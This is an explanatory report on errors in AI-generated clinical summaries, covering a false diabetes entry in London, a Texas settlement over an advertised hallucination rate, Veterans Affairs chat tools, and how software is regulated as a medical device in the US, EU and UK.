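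Links and quotations don't reveal what a summary leaves out. To find omissions, someone has to read the source notes for a random sample of patients and write down what each summary should have included. Yesil also recommends comparing the model's original drafts with the signed versions to find errors that survive review, which requires the hospital to keep the unedited drafts. The comparison shows only what the doctors changed, so someone still has to check the unchanged sentences against the record.

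### A missed need, a false need and a false diagnosis

The harm from an error depends on what staff do with the output. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a housing problem, and a tool finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 45 others. A social worker can correct most of the 45 wrong flags by reading the quotation or asking the patient. This takes time the hospital is short of, but the patient is usually there to correct the mistake.

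The ten patients with a missed need may leave hospital with nowhere safe to stay. A tool for finding social needs should therefore flag doubtful cases, as long as social workers have time to review them. Social workers should also keep asking unflagged patients about their needs. If the hospital used the tool to decide which patients social workers see, a missed need would be much more harmful, because nobody would have the conversation that could have uncovered it.

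Some false needs are more serious. A wrong entry about drug use or violence at home can affect how staff treat a patient for years, and the patient may not know it is there. The social worker's review prevents this only if the social worker also removes the false entry from the record, rather than just deciding not to mention it to the patient.

A false diagnosis can lead to unnecessary tests and treatment, and it can delay the right treatment. It is also likely to spread, because other doctors, insurers and computer programs rely on recorded diagnoses. The false diagnosis in London described in the next section began with a summary of this kind. It is therefore usually better for a tool to leave a doubtful diagnosis to a doctor than to record it as fact. But an omitted diagnosis can be just as dangerous if a doctor needs it to choose a drug.

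Later summaries can make a false diagnosis harder to remove. Eyal Klang of Mount Sinai told HIT Consultant (2026) that models can treat confident medical language as true "even when it's clearly wrong". Once a doctor has signed a discharge summary containing a false diagnosis, a model writing a later summary may repeat the diagnosis and link to the signed summary as its source. A doctor who follows the link will find that the colleague's summary does state the diagnosis.

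## A false diagnosis in London and a settlement in Texas: who answers for wrong outputs

In 2025, a healthy man in his mid-20s in London was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he didn't have diabetes. Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, had put the disease in his medical record. The person checking Annie's summary had noticed the error but saved the summary by mistake. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reconstructed the case from interviews and the patient's records.

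### From a hospital visit to a screening invitation

1. The man went to hospital with severe tonsillitis.
2. His general practice used Annie to process incoming documents. It suggests a summary and codes for each one, and a member of staff has to check them before filing.
3. Around the time of the hospital visit, an entry marked "generated by Annie AI" appeared in his record. It didn't mention tonsillitis. Instead it listed chest pain, probable heart disease, type 2 diabetes and several drugs with their doses, all of them false.
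4. The member of staff noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version.
5. The screening service was somehow told that he had diabetes, probably through his codes. The UK government's *Diabetic eye screening* guidance describes a monthly extract of data from general practices, which misses patients whose diabetes has the wrong code. A false diabetes code would have the opposite effect.
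6. The service invited him to a screening. The next day, a nurse taking a routine blood sample questioned the diagnosis, and the two of them found the entry.

The entry listed the document's source as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City". This looks more like an invented sample letter than a misreading of a real one. The text of the hospital's letter may never have reached the model, but the cause is unknown because Anima did not answer Nolan's questions. Anima had published *Full Compliance with NHS England AVT Requirements* (2025) a few weeks earlier, but that statement concerns its voice tool.

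Dr Matthew Noble, who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), called the incident a "one-off case of human error". He also told Nolan that "no documents are ever processed by AI", because Annie only makes suggestions to a human reviewer. But Annie has to process a document to suggest a summary of it, and in this case its suggestion became the record. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" if a tool produces completely inaccurate summaries.

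Both accounts are partly right. The reviewer spotted the error, which reviewers in the paediatric trial often failed to do. The safeguard failed at the next step because the software let someone file the uncorrected draft. A program could require staff to confirm any new long-term diagnosis separately. It could also search the letter for each diagnosis, like the quotation check described earlier, and flag "diabetes" if the word wasn't there.

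The patient was also lucky to have an appointment the next day with a nurse who asked questions. The NHS worker pointed out that many elderly or less literate patients might not have known anything was wrong.

### An advertised error rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four major Texas hospitals used it and that the company had announced over 5.4 million summaries in total. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. (These are the same number.)

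In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Paxton's office alleged that the rate was "likely inaccurate" and that advertising it may have broken the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, and Healthcare Dive reports that it stood by its figure. The case never went to trial, so no court decided who was right.

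The settlement took the form of an assurance of voluntary compliance, which is a formal promise about future conduct. Pieces agreed to the following:

- Its advertising must clearly disclose what its accuracy metrics mean, as Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains. Kelley Drye adds that the company can have an outside auditor substantiate them instead.
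- Hospital staff must learn how far they should rely on the products, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*.
- The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the Attorney General can end it after one year on request.

Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024), but Pieces said the settlement was not financial. The company also complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement.

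The requirement to define the metrics matters because the same tool can have very different error rates depending on the definition. Suppose a tool writes 1,000 summaries with 60 statements each. It invents 600 statements, spread over 400 summaries. Thirty of the invented statements could harm a patient, and reviewers correct 24 of those 30.

| Definition of the error rate | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
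| Summaries with any invented statement | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Invented statements | 600 / 60,000 | 1% |
| Invented statements that could cause harm | 30 / 60,000 | 0.05% |
| Harmful inventions left after review | 6 / 60,000 | 0.01% |

A company could truthfully advertise a rate of 0.01% for a tool even if four in ten of its summaries contained invented information. None of the four rates includes omissions, which were more than twice as common as inventions in Asgari and colleagues' study of consultation notes.

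The number of severe errors patients could face also depends on the denominator of Pieces' figure. If the rate were one per 100,000 summaries, 5.4 million summaries would contain at most 54 severe errors. If it were one per 100,000 statements, and each summary had 60 statements, there could be up to 3,240.

A rate this low is also very hard to prove. By the rule of three used earlier for clean checks, someone would have to check 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. Checking 300,000 statements would mean reading only about 5,000 summaries, which a company could do, but it would support a much weaker claim. A hospital that sees such a figure should ask how many outputs people checked, who chose them, and whether the checkers compared them with the full record.

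### Chat tools at Veterans Affairs

Anima and Pieces sell products designed for clinical text. Staff can also paste a note into a general chat tool and ask for a summary. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides two such tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and permits their use with patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined both in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, published in June 2026.

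The VA could not measure how often clinicians used the tools for patient care. The best indication came from an application where staff shared prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising. The VA offered training and tips on writing prompts, but it did not select the shared prompts or test their error rates.

Federal agencies must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, which serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health. The VA classed Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to consultations and drafts notes, as high-impact, so it needs testing before use, continuous monitoring and human oversight. The VA didn't class the chat tools as high-impact, although staff used them for much the same work. Its AI leaders compared them to a search engine. The inspector general rejected the comparison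 because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

The inspectors used Copilot Chat themselves to go through interview transcripts. They argue that this wasn't high-impact use because they checked the output against the sources and didn't base decisions on it. A VA doctor who carefully checks a drafted note could make the same argument. The comparison with the scribe is more convincing, since doctors are supposed to check the scribe's notes too, yet the VA still requires safeguards for the scribe.

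The most worrying finding is that the VA couldn't identify which notes were written with AI. Its patient safety reporting system receives about 180,000 reports a year, but when the inspectors searched it for mentions of AI, they found none. This is very weak evidence that the tools caused no harm. The system had no category for AI, so a safety manager might record a wrong drug as a medication error without knowing that a chat tool had drafted the note. In London, by contrast, a patient could find the source of the error himself from the words "generated by Annie AI".

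VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already warned of the risk in January. The VA then gave its patient safety centre a seat on an AI committee and started work on adding an AI category to the reporting system. It has also promised to define acceptable clinical uses and set up quality checks, with a target date of April 2027. The June report doesn't describe any patients harmed by the chat tools, but the VA had no reliable way of identifying them.

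### When software counts as a medical device

A tool's intended purpose largely determines whether a regulator checks it before sale. The same model can be ordinary software in a research office but a medical device on a ward.

**In the United States**, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Since 2016, the law has excluded several kinds of software, and an older FDA webinar lists administrative and record-keeping programs among them. Software that helps clinicians make decisions is also excluded if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, explains:

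1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or discharge summaries.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

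The guidance lists patient summaries and discharge papers among the functions that can meet the third criterion. A tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device because the doctor has no time to check its reasoning. Software that makes recommendations directly to patients is also a device.

The FDA's 2022 guidance was stricter about software that gives only one recommendation. The agency now says it won't enforce device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis for the radiologist to review. If the program also analyses the scan, the FDA will treat it as a device.

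The fourth criterion depends on what the maker intends, not on how often doctors check. The guidance describes automation bias, including the risk that people fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. It also recommends telling users about missing data and using inputs that "do not omit material information". A summary drawn from 5.8% of a patient's notes, the average in the seven-hospital study, might not meet that standard if a doctor used it to choose a treatment. But the guidance is not legally binding and sets no maximum error rate.

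**In the European Union**, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, and the Brussels team classified its assistant this way. An independent body must assess commercial products in these classes.

The EU's AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems, covering matters such as accuracy, transparency and human oversight. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, explains that AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment. These duties have not yet taken effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets these dates:

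| Systems | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act itself, including emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under other EU safety laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system in use before its compliance date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Hospitals will need to know whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

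In the United Kingdom, Annie was registered as a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, which also includes bandages. Nolan reports that a tool may belong in the stricter Class 2a if staff rely on its output to make decisions about care. Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that software gains a medical purpose when it transforms a text instead of only recording it. He said most such tools in common use were in Class I and some companies were "scrambling" to move up. Anima was among those applying for Class 2a.

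Consider a pipeline that reads letters and records whether a patient has diabetes. The table shows how its status would probably change depending on how it is used.

| Use | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting patients for a study | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
| Sorting letters or preparing bills | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |
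| Summarising a patient's letters to help a doctor choose treatment | Not a device if it meets the four criteria | Device, probably class IIa | Device, Class I or 2a |
| Advising the patient directly on treatment | Device | Device | Device |

A tool can move down the table even if its software stays the same. If a hospital first uses the pipeline to count patients and later shows its answers to doctors, a false entry that would have slightly distorted a study could lead to the wrong treatment. Before showing doctors the answers, the hospital needs to recheck the pipeline's legal status and test it for the new use.

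The London case also shows that administration is hard to separate from care. Filing a letter and choosing a code look like office work, but the code probably triggered the invitation without any doctor deciding that the patient needed screening.

### Who collects reports of errors

ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. In 2026, it extended its Problem Reporting Network to cover suspected AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they issue a warning with recommended precautions and inform those concerned, such as the manufacturer and regulators.

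This could help hospitals a great deal, because a fault that looks like a one-off in London might prove common if twenty practices reported it. But like the staff ratings in Brussels, the reports can't show how often a tool is wrong, because ECRI doesn't know how many outputs each tool produced.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small, and people who have seen errors may be more likely to respond. But the large share who were unsure suggests that many hospitals don't have the information to tell whether such errors have occurred.

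Marking generated text would make errors easier to trace. A separate part of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text so that computers can detect it, and since 2 December 2026 this has applied to older systems as well as new ones. The rule exempts tools that only assist with standard editing. A mark may also disappear when a doctor copies a draft into the record, so hospitals would do better to store the source of each entry in the record system.

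### Whether the rules should be stricter

People who want lighter rules argue that regulation delays useful tools. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) quotes the FDA's commissioner as saying that the new guidance would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". It also notes that the agency, unusually, made these substantial changes without asking for public comment. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought it imposed conditions that were not in the law. VA leaders prioritized quick access and wanted to manage risk at "the lowest reasonable level".

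In Europe, the dispute is mainly about duplication. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, a statement by the device industry association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists find cancer. The association says the software's maker already has to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety after sale, so a separate AI assessment would repeat the work without protecting patients any better. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants to keep the AI Act's requirements, partly because they cover training for the people who use these systems. It argues that guidance can resolve the overlaps without changing the law.

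The European Commission proposed exempting medical devices from most of the AI Act, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz reports that the Parliament and the member states rejected this in May 2026. The July amendment does let the Commission limit specific duties where device law already gives equal protection. A wider reform of device law is still under way, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the Parliament planned to vote on it in December. The TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warns that the member states' version of the reform would reduce independent checks, though the association represents companies that carry them out.

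The duplication argument is reasonable for a cancer detection program that has already gone through a full device assessment. It is much weaker for a summary tool that the FDA doesn't regulate or that a British company has registered in the lowest class. A hospital may have only the seller's own figures for judging such a tool, and the Pieces case shows that those figures can mean little when the measure behind them isn't defined.

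Lighter rules also assume that a person will catch the errors. Noble blamed the London incident on human error, and VA leaders stressed the responsibility of individual users. Holding staff responsible for checking a draft is fair if they have the source and enough time to read it, but much less fair when the tool has left out the important note or when the hospital bought the tool to save the time that checking would take.

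Approval before sale wouldn't solve all of this. Suppliers change their models often, and a test at one hospital may not apply at another. Requirements to mark generated entries, publish what counts as an error, and regularly check a random sample of outputs would cost much less than a full device assessment. The London patient told Nolan that AI tools could save the NHS time and money. He wanted "stringent oversight" but didn't want his case to become an excuse for abandoning the tools.
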